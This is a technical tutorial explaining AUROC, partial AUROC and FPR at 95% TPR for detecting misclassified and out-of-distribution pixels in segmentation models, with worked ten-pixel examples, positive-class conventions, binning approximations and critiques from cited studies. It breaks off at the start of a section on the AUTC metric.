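# Metrics for detecting wrong and unfamiliar predictions in segmentation models: AUROC, AUPR, FPR at 95% TPR and adaptive calibration error

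## What the metrics are given: pixels, scores and labels

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, pedestrian or sky, to every pixel of an image. It is one of the dense prediction tasks, in which a model produces an output for each pixel or LiDAR point. Typical uses are automated driving and analysing medical scans. The models make mistakes, and they also meet objects that were not in their training data. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a street scene with a tiger in it, where a leading model of the time labelled the tiger's pixels "person" with high confidence.

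A segmentation model that gives each pixel a usable confidence could warn of both wrong and unfamiliar predictions. Four metrics are commonly used to judge these confidences. AUROC, AUPR and FPR at 95% TPR measure how well a score ranks wrong or unfamiliar pixels above correct, familiar ones. Adaptive calibration error measures how well the confidences match how often the predictions are correct. *Triggering Failures* (Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues, 2021), a paper on finding unknown objects in street scenes, reports all four. Each metric is computed from a very long list of pixels, each with a number and a yes-or-no label.

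### From logits to one score per pixel

For each pixel, the last layer of a typical segmentation model outputs one real number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the K logits z of a pixel into K probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest probability. That probability, called the maximum softmax probability, is the usual measure of confidence. If a pixel has logits of 2 for road, 1 for pavement and 0 for car, softmax gives probabilities of .67, .24 and .09, so the model predicts road with a confidence of .67. An anomaly score should be higher when the prediction is more suspect, and the simplest choice is one minus the confidence, here .33. Scoring every pixel this way produces an image of scores that matches the image of predicted classes pixel for pixel. *Better than Average* (Guarino,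 Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) calls this an uncertainty map. The map for one picture from Cityscapes, a standard dataset of European street scenes, holds about two million scores.

Other formulas use the same outputs differently. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), a study of medical scans, uses the normalised entropy of the softmax probabilities,

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c \log p_c,$$

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when all classes are equally likely. The example pixel has an entropy of .76. Entropy and one minus the confidence can disagree about which of two pixels is more suspect. A pixel with probabilities .5, .5 and 0 has the lower confidence, but a pixel with .6, .2 and .2 has the higher entropy (.87 against .63). A change of formula can therefore change the ranking, and with it every metric, while the model and its predictions stay as they were.

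A third option is to skip the softmax and use the largest logit as the confidence. *DDStereo* (2026), which detects road anomalies with a stereo camera, describes both versions of the confidence term in its own score, which is the maximum softmax probability with a softmax and the maximum logit with no normalisation. The difference matters because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, even though the largest logit is six times as high.

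The score need not come from a softmax. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) note that Mask2Former, a well-known architecture, does not follow the logits-and-softmax pattern. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) takes a single logit for "road" and inverts its sigmoid, so confident road pixels score near 0 and everything else near 1. Besnier and colleagues train a second network to estimate the probability that the first one is wrong. The ranking metrics work with any of these scores, as long as each pixel has one number and it is known whether higher means more or less likely to be wrong or unfamiliar. The same holds for LiDAR, where *ReinSeg* (2026) gives each measured point an anomaly score.

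### Two things to detect

There is no ground truth for a pixel's uncertainty, so the scores can't be checked directly. Blum and colleagues give this as their reason for testing scores on a substitute task. They treat the score as the output of a yes/no detector and measure how well it finds pixels of a known kind.

The common form of that test comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which posed two problems for classifiers of images, text and speech. The first was to predict whether a classifier had made an error on a test example. Hendrycks and Gimpel split the test set into correctly and incorrectly classified examples and measured how well the maximum softmax probability separated the two groups. The second was to tell whether an example came from a different distribution from the training data.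 For this they mixed the ordinary test set with examples from elsewhere, such as small photographs of ten kinds of object (the CIFAR-10 dataset) with photographs of scenes, or handwritten digits with random noise. They evaluated both problems with AUROC and AUPR. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". The same setup applies to segmentation with little change beyond treating each pixel as a separate example.

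Misclassification detection looks for pixels whose predicted class is wrong. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for pixels of objects or conditions that the model was not trained on, as opposed to in-distribution (ID) pixels. Both can use the same scores. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) lists the maximum logit and entropy among the scores that misclassification detection can borrow from OOD work. The two problems differ in where the yes/no label comes from.

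In misclassification detection, a pixel is labelled an error if the model's predicted class differs from the true class marked by an annotator. *UA-Net* (Lucke, Krajewska-Trávar and colleagues, 2026) labels pixels this way in microscope images of nuclear fuel particles, whose layers the model has to outline. Because the labels depend on the model's predictions, a different model produces a different set of labels on the same images.

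In OOD detection, a person or the way the dataset was built determines the label before any model runs. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of road scenes, starts from the 19 classes on which most street-scene models train. Whatever fits one of those classes is "not anomaly", and a region that clearly fits none, such as an animal on the road, is "anomaly". Ambiguous regions, and things of no interest in the context such as mountains in the background, are "void", and the evaluation ignores them. At least three people reviewed each image. Blum and colleagues produce part of their data with less effort by pasting cut-out objects into street scenes, which fixes the label of every pasted pixel. Recent work still uses the 19-class definition, for example *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

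"Out of distribution" (OOD) can refer to familiar classes in unfamiliar settings as well as to unknown objects. In their main experiments, de Jorge and colleagues count a whole image as OOD if it comes from an Indian city or shows fog, rain, snow or night, because their models were trained on European cities in mostly good weather. A model may well label many pixels in these images correctly. It cannot label an unknown object correctly, because none of its classes fit, but the evaluation rules determine whether those pixels also count as errors.

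The tasks are similar enough that one can sometimes substitute for the other. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) tried choosing a threshold for detecting OOD images using only misclassified ID images. With the maximum softmax probability as the score, and three networks trained on CIFAR-10, the detector's error was only slightly higher than with a threshold chosen on real OOD images. It rose from 11.6% to 11.8% for one network and from 11.7% to 12.3% for the network with the largest increase. This result is about thresholds on small photographs, and it does not show that a score that is good at one task will be good at the other.

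### Ten pixels and one threshold

A detector flags every pixel whose score is at or above a threshold and passes the rest. A positive is a pixel the detector should flag, which means a misclassified pixel in the first task and an OOD pixel in the second. All other evaluated pixels are negatives. The same ten pixels will illustrate the arithmetic and the metrics built on it.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
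|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly score | .95 | .90 | .80 | .70 | .60 | .50 | .40 | .30 | .20 | .10 |
| Positive? | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

At a threshold of .70, the detector flags the first four of the ten pixels. Each pixel then falls into one cell of a two-by-two table, the confusion matrix.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2 true positives, TP (.95, .80) | 2 false positives, FP (.90, .70) |
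| Not flagged | 1 false negative, FN (.50) | 5 true negatives, TN (.60, .40, .30, .20, .10) |

Four ratios follow from these counts.

| Quantity | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR), or recall: share of positives flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 2/3 = 67% |
| False positive rate (FPR): share of negatives flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 2/7 = 29% |
| Precision: share of flagged pixels that are positives | TP / (TP + FP) | 2/4 = 50% |
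| Prevalence: share of evaluated pixels that are positives | (TP + FN) / all | 3/10 = 30% |

FPR divides the two false alarms by the total number of negatives, while precision divides the number of correct detections by the number of all flagged items, including the two false alarms.

The table leaves out accuracy, the share of correct decisions, because a detector can score well on it without finding any positives. At this threshold, the detector is right on about seven of ten pixels, and so is a detector that flags nothing. Hendrycks and Gimpel set accuracy aside because always guessing "negative" looks good when negatives are far more common. In segmentation, negatives usually are far more common. From the pixel shares that Chan and colleagues list, anomalies make up about 14% of the evaluated pixels in their general anomaly dataset and about 0.3% in their dataset of obstacles on the road,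 where a detector that never flags anything is right 99.7% of the time. In misclassification detection, the prevalence of positives is the model's error rate, so it falls as the model improves.

Each threshold gives one confusion matrix. AUROC and AUPR summarise performance across all thresholds, while FPR at 95% TPR uses only the threshold that gives that TPR. Computing these metrics over millions of pixels can require approximation. For example, *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) uses 400 evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1 and sums the four confusion matrix counts over all images at each threshold.

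### Which group is "positive"

The definition of a positive given above is a convention, and many papers reverse it. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced the detector ODIN, treats ID images as positive and OOD images as negative. Its TPR is the share of familiar images that the detector accepts, and its FPR is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector wrongly accepts. Chan and colleagues also report an "FPR at 95% TPR", but they treat anomalies as positive, so their FPR is the share of ordinary pixels wrongly flagged as anomalous.

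Relabelling the ten pixels changes the metrics, even though the detector makes the same ten decisions. We now keep the threshold but call the seven sound pixels positive, and count a pixel as "detected" when its score is below .70. TPR is then 5/7, or 71%, FPR is 1/3, precision is 5/6 and prevalence is 70%. The new TPR is one minus the old FPR, and the new FPR is one minus the old TPR. Precision rises from 50% to 83%, but no such rule links the old and new precision without the prevalence.

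On real data, the choice of positive class can change the score greatly. Lucke and colleagues report average precision, a summary of precision over all thresholds, for the same detector with each choice. It is 0.999 with correctly classified pixels as positive and 0.395 with errors as positive. Only the second figure is very informative about how well the detector finds errors, because correct pixels are so common in their images that almost any selection would consist mostly of them.

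Neither convention is standard. Among general works on OOD detection, the survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, takes ID as positive, and so does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Some papers use both. *Average of Pruning* (2023) treats misclassified examples as negatives for AUROC and FPR at 95% TPR, but as positives for a metric it names AUPR-Err. Besnier and colleagues explain AUROC as the chance that a "certain" example outranks an uncertain one, which suggests that certain examples are positive, but they explain FPR at 95% TPR in terms of a guaranteed number of detected errors, which suggests that errors are. Comparing results across papers therefore requires knowing which pixels each paper counted as positive. From here on, positives are the suspect pixels unless the text says otherwise.

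### The right order and the right probability

The scores affect the confusion matrix only by determining which pixels lie above the threshold, so only their order matters. If we halve all ten scores and the threshold, the same four pixels are flagged. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation* that "a ranking score need not itself have probability semantics".

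Whether the scores are correct as probabilities is separate from whether they rank the pixels well. If each of the ten scores were the chance that its pixel is a positive, the expected number of positives would be the sum of the scores, 5.45, but there are only three. Halving the scores brings the sum to about 2.7, which is much closer, without changing the order of the pixels. Conversely, a detector that gives every pixel a score of .30 matches the overall frequency of positives exactly but cannot tell any pixel from another.

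De Jorge and colleagues describe an ideal for both misclassification detection and calibration. For misclassification detection, sorting predictions from least to most confident should put every error before every correct prediction. For calibration, 90% of the predictions made with 90% probability should be correct.

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that confidence scores can help detect unfamiliar inputs even when they are poor probabilities. Given random noise, their digit classifier predicted some digit with an average probability of 91%, which is far too high for an input that contains no digit. Real digits tended to get even higher values, so the scores could separate most of them from the noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel also cite the mean confidence of 80% on the images that their CIFAR-10 classifier got wrong, but that is weaker evidence of bad probabilities than it looks. A classifier that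 gave 95% to every image and was right on 95% of them would have a confidence of 95% on its mistakes, and its probabilities would be correct.

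## AUROC: the chance that a pair of pixels is ranked correctly

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This curve plots TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold.

### Drawing the curve

With a threshold above .95, the detector flags none of the ten example pixels, so TPR and FPR are both 0. As the threshold drops past one pixel at a time, each of the three positives adds 1/3 to TPR and each of the seven negatives adds 1/7 to FPR.

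| Threshold | Newly flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| above .95 | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| .95 | positive | 1/3 | 0 |
| .90 | negative | 1/3 | 1/7 |
| .80 | positive | 2/3 | 1/7 |
| .70 | negative | 2/3 | 2/7 |
| .60 | negative | 2/3 | 3/7 |
| .50 | positive | 1 | 3/7 |
| .40 to .10 | four negatives | 1 | 4/7, rising to 1 |

These points form a staircase from the bottom left corner of the plot to the top right. The area under it consists of seven columns, one for each negative and each 1/7 wide. The first column has a height of 1/3, the next two have a height of 2/3 and the last four have a height of 1, so the area is 17/21, or about .810. A perfect detector's staircase would rise straight to a TPR of 1 before moving right, which gives an area of 1.

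### The area as a share of pairs

The height of a column is the share of positives that score higher than that column's negative. The average height is therefore the share of all positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher, so AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn positive outscores a randomly drawn negative. In the example, three positives and seven negatives form 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. The positive at .95 outscores all seven negatives, the one at .80 outscores six and the one at .50 outscores four, so 17 of the 21 pairs are in the right order.

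Pixels with equal scores need a rule. If pixel 5, a negative, had a score of .50 instead of .60, it would tie with the positive pixel 6. The threshold would pass both at once, and the curve would move diagonally up and to the right. The area under that diagonal is halfway between the areas for the two possible orders, so the tied pair counts as half and AUROC becomes 17.5/21, or .833. For P positives with scores s⁺ and N negatives with scores s⁻, the general formula is

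$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{PN}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i^+ > s_j^-] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i^+ = s_j^-]\right)$$

where **1**[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

This probability is also the Wilcoxon statistic, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. Hanley and McNeil explained the connection for radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (1982). In their example, one reader rated brain scans of 58 normal and 51 abnormal patients on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Of the 2,958 possible pairs of one normal and one abnormal scan, the reader rated the abnormal scan higher in 2,487 and gave both scans the same rating in 310. Counting ties as half gives .893, which equals the area under the ROC curve when its points are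 joined by straight lines. This equality holds however the scores are distributed.

### What leaves AUROC unchanged

A score that carries no information about the label has an expected AUROC of .5, because a positive pixel is as likely to score above a negative one as below it. A detector that gives every pixel the same score also gets .5, since every pair is a tie. Values well below .5 often mean that someone has passed confidences to software that takes anomaly scores. For the ten pixels, that mistake turns .810 into .190.

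AUROC depends only on how the scores order the pixels, so applying a strictly increasing function to the scores doesn't change it. For example, one minus the confidence and the negative logarithm of the confidence have the same AUROC. This doesn't extend to the logits, because dividing them all by the same number can reorder pixels when there are three or more classes. Rounding can also change AUROC by creating ties. In 32-bit arithmetic, softmax rounds the confidence to exactly 1 once the top logit leads by about 17, so pixels with leads of 18 and 25 tie.

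Prevalence doesn't affect AUROC either, because TPR depends only on the positives and FPR only on the negatives. If each of the seven negatives appeared a hundred times, 1,700 of 2,100 pairs would be in order, so AUROC would still be .810. But precision at the threshold of .70 would fall from 2 in 4 to 2 in 202.

That invariance requires the extra negatives to score like the old ones. Suppose the hundred new negatives are instead pixels of clear sky that all score below .50. Then 317 of 321 pairs are in order and AUROC rises to .988, although the detector still makes the same mistakes on the original ten pixels. *AUPIMO* (Bertoldo, Ameln and colleagues, 2024), a paper on finding defects in product photographs, repeats the common complaint that extreme class imbalance at the pixel level inflates AUROC. The copied negatives show that imbalance alone cannot do that, but many easy negatives can,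 and large areas of plain background are likely to supply them. The invariance also doesn't make AUROC comparable between two segmentation models in misclassification detection, because changing the model changes which pixels are positive.

AUROC also stays the same when the positive class is swapped and the scores change sign. An anomalous pixel that had a higher anomaly score than an ordinary one now has a lower familiarity score, so the pair is still ranked correctly. The literature's conflicting conventions about which class is positive therefore don't affect AUROC, although they do affect AUPR and FPR at 95% TPR.

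### What the average hides

AUROC is the equally weighted average of the TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 1. Many of those FPRs are too high to be useful in practice. In a street image with two million pixels, nearly all of them ordinary, an FPR of 30% means about 600,000 false alarms. Yet the part of the curve above 30% can contribute up to .70 to the AUROC.

A detector with a high AUROC can therefore still make obvious mistakes. Bertoldo and colleagues show two photographs of pills from a dataset on which the defect detector EfficientAD reached an AUROC of 98.7%. EfficientAD gave higher anomaly scores to the flawless pill than to the defective one.

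Two detectors can also have the same AUROC but make very different mistakes. Suppose detectors A and B each rank ten pixels, three of them positive, from most to least suspect.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive? (A) | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Positive? (B) | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

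Detector A ranks 7 + 7 + 3 pairs correctly and detector B ranks 6 + 6 + 5, so both have an AUROC of 17/21, the same as the original detector. Detector A finds two positives without a false alarm but raises four before it finds the third. Detector B starts with a false alarm but finds all three positives with only two in total, so its curve starts below A's and later rises above it. Detector A would suit a car that brakes whenever a pixel is flagged, while B would suit a person who checks every flagged pixel so as to miss nothing.

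Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) raise a different objection in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, that AUROC ignores the distance between scores. They simulated scores for nine imaginary detectors, two of which have the same AUROC of 95.49%. One of these two gives familiar and OOD images such similar scores that a slightly wrong threshold causes many false alarms or many misses. Their proposed metric, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), rewards wide separation by averaging the false positive and false negative rates over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

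This objection is only partly convincing. Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores can widen the gap between two groups without improving the detector, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to such changes. Their concern about choosing a threshold is sounder. If ordinary pixels score up to .3 and anomalies start at .4 in one city, but ordinary pixels score up to .7 and anomalies start at .8 in another, AUROC is 1 in each city, yet no single threshold perfectly separates anomalies from ordinary pixels in both.

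### Partial AUROC

One response to the useless thresholds is to measure the area only up to some maximum FPR, u, and divide by u so that a perfect detector still gets 1:

$$\text{partial AUROC} = \frac{1}{u}\int_0^u \text{TPR}\;d(\text{FPR})$$

With u = 1/7, detector A gets .67 and detector B gets 0. A drawback of this version is that chance performance scores u/2, which changes with the limit. A common standardised version keeps chance at .5 and perfection at 1:

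$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{a - u^2/2}{u - u^2/2}\right)$$

Here a is the area up to u before any division. Detector A now gets .82 and detector B gets .46. Lightning AI's *AUROC*, the documentation for a metric in a widely used software library, describes a setting for the maximum FPR that gives a standardised partial area. Readers need both the limit and the scaling to interpret a reported partial AUROC.

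The choice of region can also determine which detector scores higher. If we measure only the area above a TPR of 2/3, as someone who needs high recall might, detector A gets 3/7 of the available area and detector B gets 5/7.

Industrial inspection uses similar limits, but with a different vertical axis. AUPRO, which Bertoldo and colleagues compare with AUROC, averages the share of each defect that is found. It usually stops at an FPR of 30%, because defect outlines are thought to be meaningless above that rate. Their own metric, AUPIMO, covers FPRs from 0.001% to 0.01%, measured only on flawless images. A newer inspection benchmark, MVTec AD 2, uses AUPRO with a limit of 5%. *SuperAD* (2025) cites average scores on this benchmark of 58.7% for the detector EfficientAD and 53.8% for PatchCore, another detector. The stricter limit is not the only reason for these low scores, since the benchmark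 also has harder images, such as those of transparent and reflective objects.

### Computing it on hundreds of millions of pixels

Comparing every pair is out of the question at this scale. A single two-million-pixel image with 0.3% anomalies already has about 12 billion pairs. Sorting avoids the comparisons. If R is the sum of the positives' ranks, counted from the lowest score upwards and with tied pixels sharing their average rank, then

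$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{R - P(P+1)/2}{PN}$$

In the original example, the positives have ranks 10, 8 and 5, so the numerator is 23 − 6 = 17. This gives an exact result but needs all the scores at once. A hundred street images have about 200 million scores, which take up 800 megabytes at four bytes each, not counting labels and the working space for the sort. *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*, from the OOD detection library pytorch-ood, contains a warning about this memory use. The library's segmentation mode computes AUROC for each image and averages the results. This needs much less memory but measures something different, because it never compares a positive in one image with a negative in another.

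A histogram makes it possible to compare pixels from different images using little memory. The program divides the range of scores into bins, adds up the positives and negatives in each bin image by image, and draws the curve from the totals. Pixels in the same bin are treated as ties, which changes AUROC by at most half the share of positive-negative pairs that fall in the same bin.

With four bins of width .25, four of the 21 pairs from the original ten pixels have both pixels in the same bin, so they are tied. Sixteen other pairs are in order, and each tie counts as half, so the histogram gives 18/21, or .857, instead of .810. Counting the ties as all wrong or all right gives bounds of .762 and .952. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has settings that compute lower and upper estimates for the same purpose.

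Coarse bins can raise or lower the AUROC, but they lower it when the curve is smooth and bulges upwards, because straight lines between points run below the curve. For Hanley and McNeil's five-point ratings, the area was .893 with straight lines and .911 with a fitted smooth curve.

The position of the bins matters as much as their number. TensorFlow's metric and PyTorch's *torcheval.metrics.functional.binary_binned_auroc* both use 200 thresholds by default. TensorFlow's documentation warns that the approximation may be poor when scores cluster around 0 or 1, which is common with segmentation models that are confident about most pixels. If 90% of negatives and 20% of positives had anomaly scores below .005, about 18% of all pairs would fall in the lowest bin, and that bin alone could make AUROC wrong by .09.

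A setting in Lightning AI's library can make the clustering worse by applying a sigmoid to all the scores if any of them lies outside the range from 0 to 1. If the anomaly score is the negative of the largest logit, every pixel with a largest logit above about 5.3 then falls in the lowest of 200 evenly spaced bins.

Placing the bin edges at quantiles, so that each bin holds an equal share of pixels, deals with most of this. Xu and Cormode (2025), in *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves*, studied this for organisations that cannot pool their raw scores. With Q⁺ exact quantiles for the positives and Q⁻ for the negatives, they proved that the area between the true and approximate ROC curves is at most

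$$\frac{1}{2(Q^+ - 1)} + \frac{1}{2(Q^- - 1)}$$

The error in AUROC cannot be larger than that area. A hundred quantiles per class guarantee an error of about .01 or less, and in the paper's experiments the error was often close to .001. The guarantee for quantiles estimated from histograms also assumes that the scores have no sharp spikes. The method stayed accurate on a dataset where 40% of negatives scored below .01, but those were not segmentation scores. A simpler remedy is to take the logarithm of the anomaly scores before choosing the bins, which spreads out the values near 0 and leaves the exact AUROC unchanged.

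Another option is to sample pixels at random. *Evaluating Models*, a guide to the uncertainty-estimation library TorchUncertainty, describes using 1% of pixels by default for calibration metrics in segmentation, though not for AUROC. For AUROC, the number of sampled positives usually limits the precision. With 10,000 positives, far more negatives and an AUROC of .9, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of at most about .003. This covers only the error from sampling this set of pixels. It would greatly understate the uncertainty about performance on new images, because the formula treats pixels as independent, while neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together.

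## FPR at 95% TPR: the false alarms at one fixed recall

FPR at 95% TPR, or FPR95, is the share of ordinary pixels that a detector flags when its threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of the suspect ones. It corresponds to a single point on the ROC curve. Lower is better, and a perfect detector scores 0.

### Finding the threshold

To compute FPR95, sort the positives' scores from highest to lowest and go down the list until it includes at least 95% of the positives. The last score included is the threshold. Then count the negatives that score at or above it and divide by the total number of negatives. For P positives and N negatives,

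$$\text{FPR95} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[s_j^- \ge t]$$

where t is the k-th highest positive score and k is 0.95P rounded up.

The ten example pixels include three positives. Since 95% of three is 2.85, the detector has to catch all three, and the lowest score among them is .50. Three of the seven negatives score higher (.90, .70 and .60), so FPR95 is 3/7, or 43%.

Detectors A and B from the AUROC section have the same AUROC as this one, but their FPRs at 95% TPR are 4/7 and 2/7. A flags four of the seven negatives before its last positive, and B flags two.

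Random scores give an FPR95 of about .95, because a random detector flags positives and negatives at the same rate. If all pixels have the same score, FPR95 is 1, because any threshold that flags one pixel flags them all.

### Swapping the positive class

FPR95 changes to 2/3 if the seven sound pixels are the positives. The detector has to accept at least 95% of them, which again means all seven. One of them has an anomaly score of .90, so the detector accepts every pixel scoring up to .90, including two of the three errors, at .80 and .50.

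The two versions of FPR95 use different points on the same ROC curve. With familiar pixels as positives, FPR95 is the share of suspect pixels that the detector misses when it flags 5% of the familiar ones. This equals one minus the TPR at 5% FPR with suspect pixels as positives.

This choice can change which detector looks better. Two of the detectors that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated have the same AUROC, 84.68%. When each catches 95% of the unfamiliar images, the first flags 60.8% of the familiar ones and the second flags 46.3%. But when each flags 5% of the familiar images, the first misses 46.5% of the unfamiliar ones and the second misses 80.1%.

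### From patch matching to unfamiliar images

Researchers who compare image patches used this metric about a decade before it appeared in OOD detection. Building a 3D model from photographs requires recognising when two small patches show the same physical point. In *Learning Local Image Descriptors* (2007), Winder and Brown tested methods for this on 50,000 matching and 50,000 non-matching pairs from photographs of Notre Dame. They tuned the methods on the area under the ROC curve but reported the percentage of false matches when a method detects 95% of the correct ones. *Learning to Compare Image Patches via Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) calls this figure FPR95, and *Learning Spread-out Local Feature Descriptors* (2017) describes it as the standard metric of earlier work.

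ODIN introduced the metric to OOD detection in 2017, and the pytorch-ood documentation still cites the ODIN paper for it. Liang and colleagues cited earlier work for AUROC and AUPR but none for FPR at 95% TPR, so a link to patch matching is plausible but unproven.

ODIN divides a classifier's logits by a constant and slightly alters the image before computing the confidence. In the best-known result, the familiar images came from CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones were crops from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% and raised AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1%. Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's two settings to minimise FPR95, the same metric they reported, on 1,000 held-out images from each unfamiliar dataset. Their "detection error" adds no information, because at a TPR of 95% it is always half the FPR plus 2.5 percentage points.

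### The hardest positives set the result

The threshold depends only on the score of the positive at the 95% mark, so raising the scores of the positives above it doesn't change FPR95. If the hardest positives score below most of the negatives, FPR95 can be very high even for a detector that finds nearly all the other positives.

Two detectors with nearly equal recall at a low FPR can have very different FPR95 values. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025) introduced ISSU, a benchmark of Indian street scenes. On its still images, the detectors RbA and Pebal, both trained without examples of anomalies, find 93.6% and 93.3% of the anomalous pixels at an FPR of 5%, but their FPR95 values are 73.4% and 9.2%. Raising RbA's recall by 1.4 points to reach 95% therefore adds 68 points of FPR.

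Most of RbA's false alarms seem to come from a small group of images. Its FPR95 is 5.6% on the 848 daytime images and 97.4% on the 132 taken at night or in bad weather.

Laskar and colleagues found anomalies that RbA missed wholly or partly even at the threshold for 95% recall, in images where it wrongly flagged most of the other pixels. They also plotted ROC curves for RbA and another detector, UNO, both trained on European streets and with examples of anomalies. Both reached a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 15% or less, after which the curves stayed flat for a long stretch. A version of RbA trained without such examples had an FPR95 of 97.3% on the still images, which is worse than chance, although it found 70.5% of the anomalous pixels at an FPR of 5%.

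Object borders can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. A square object 20 pixels wide has 400 pixels, and 76 of them (19%) lie on its border. A detector that finds the whole interior still needs 56 of those 76 border pixels to reach 95% recall. The border makes up less than 5% of the area only when the square is at least 79 pixels wide.

Border pixels are often hard because an annotator's outline may be off by a pixel or two and because many models compute scores on a coarse grid. Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, describe a detector whose initial scores lie on a grid 16 times coarser than the image in each direction, so an object 20 pixels wide is barely wider than one grid cell.

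SAFe then averages the scores within each segment that a separate model, SAM3, outlines. It also gives the lowest score in the image to everything that SAM3 identifies as road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky. On the Fishyscapes photographs of small obstacles, these steps raised average precision from 60.4% to 81.3%, but FPR95 worsened from 2.5% to 11.0%, possibly because some obstacle pixels fell inside a "road" segment. Those pixels would get the lowest score in the image, so a detector could only catch them by flagging the entire image. Delić and colleagues consider the steps worthwhile because of the gain in average precision, but someone who needs 95% recall would prefer the version without them.

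### Sampling error and software

A steep trade-off between recall and false alarms also makes FPR95 noisy. If r is the increase in FPR for each unit of TPR near the threshold, and the pixels are independent, the standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{r^2\,\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{P} + \frac{\text{FPR95}\,(1-\text{FPR95})}{N}}$$

For RbA on the ISSU still images, r averages about 49 between the two known points. Even with 10,000 independent positives, the standard error of the FPR would be about 11 percentage points, compared with at most about 0.3 points for an AUROC of .9. The formula's straight-line approximation is crude for such a sudden jump, but dependence between real pixels makes the true uncertainty larger.

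A safer way to estimate the uncertainty is to resample whole images, with replacement, and recompute FPR95 each time. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) similarly resample whole episodes for detectors that monitor a simulated lunar lander, because the scores within one episode are related.

Software libraries also differ in how they pick the threshold. The libraries pytorch-ood and detectors both use the first threshold at which TPR is at least 95%, but pytorch-ood treats OOD examples as positive and detectors treats ID examples as positive. TorchUncertainty uses the threshold whose TPR is closest to 95%, even if it is below 95%.

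With millions of distinct scores, the "at least" and "closest" rules nearly always agree. They can differ a lot when many pixels share a score, as happens when a detector scores whole segments. Suppose recall jumps from 94% to 100% when the detector flags the last object. The "at least" rule gives the FPR at 100% recall, while the "closest" rule gives the FPR at 94%. Interpolation, which appears in the detectors code only as a disabled line, would give a value in between. Without ties, interpolation would make no difference, because each positive adds a vertical step to the ROC curve, where FPR is constant.

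### A threshold chosen with the test labels

Finding the threshold for 95% recall requires knowing which test pixels are anomalous. A deployed system does not have those labels, and a threshold that catches 95% of one kind of anomaly may catch a far smaller share of another.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues demonstrated this with ODIN on a network trained on CIFAR-10. They set one threshold so that ODIN flagged 5% of the familiar images, then applied it to three unfamiliar datasets. ODIN missed 4.3% of the Tiny ImageNet images, 11.4% of the LSUN scene photographs and 50.9% of the SVHN house-number photographs. Setting the threshold on a fourth unfamiliar dataset, CIFAR-100, reduced the misses on SVHN to 17.0%, but ODIN then flagged 19.6% of the familiar images. Computing FPR95 separately for each dataset hides this problem because each calculation uses its own threshold.

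Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on familiar data or on a separate set of anomalies, and using the same threshold for all test sets. Mittag and colleagues set their alarm thresholds on fault-free runs only, usually at a high percentile of the scores. When familiar examples are the positives, the FPR95 threshold also depends only on familiar data, so this version is closer to what a deployed system can do. The familiar data must still resemble the conditions in which the system will be used, including the camera and the weather.

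### AUTC and the distance between scores

The area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed as a way to reward separation, has the following formula, where FNR is the false negative rate, or the share of positives missed:

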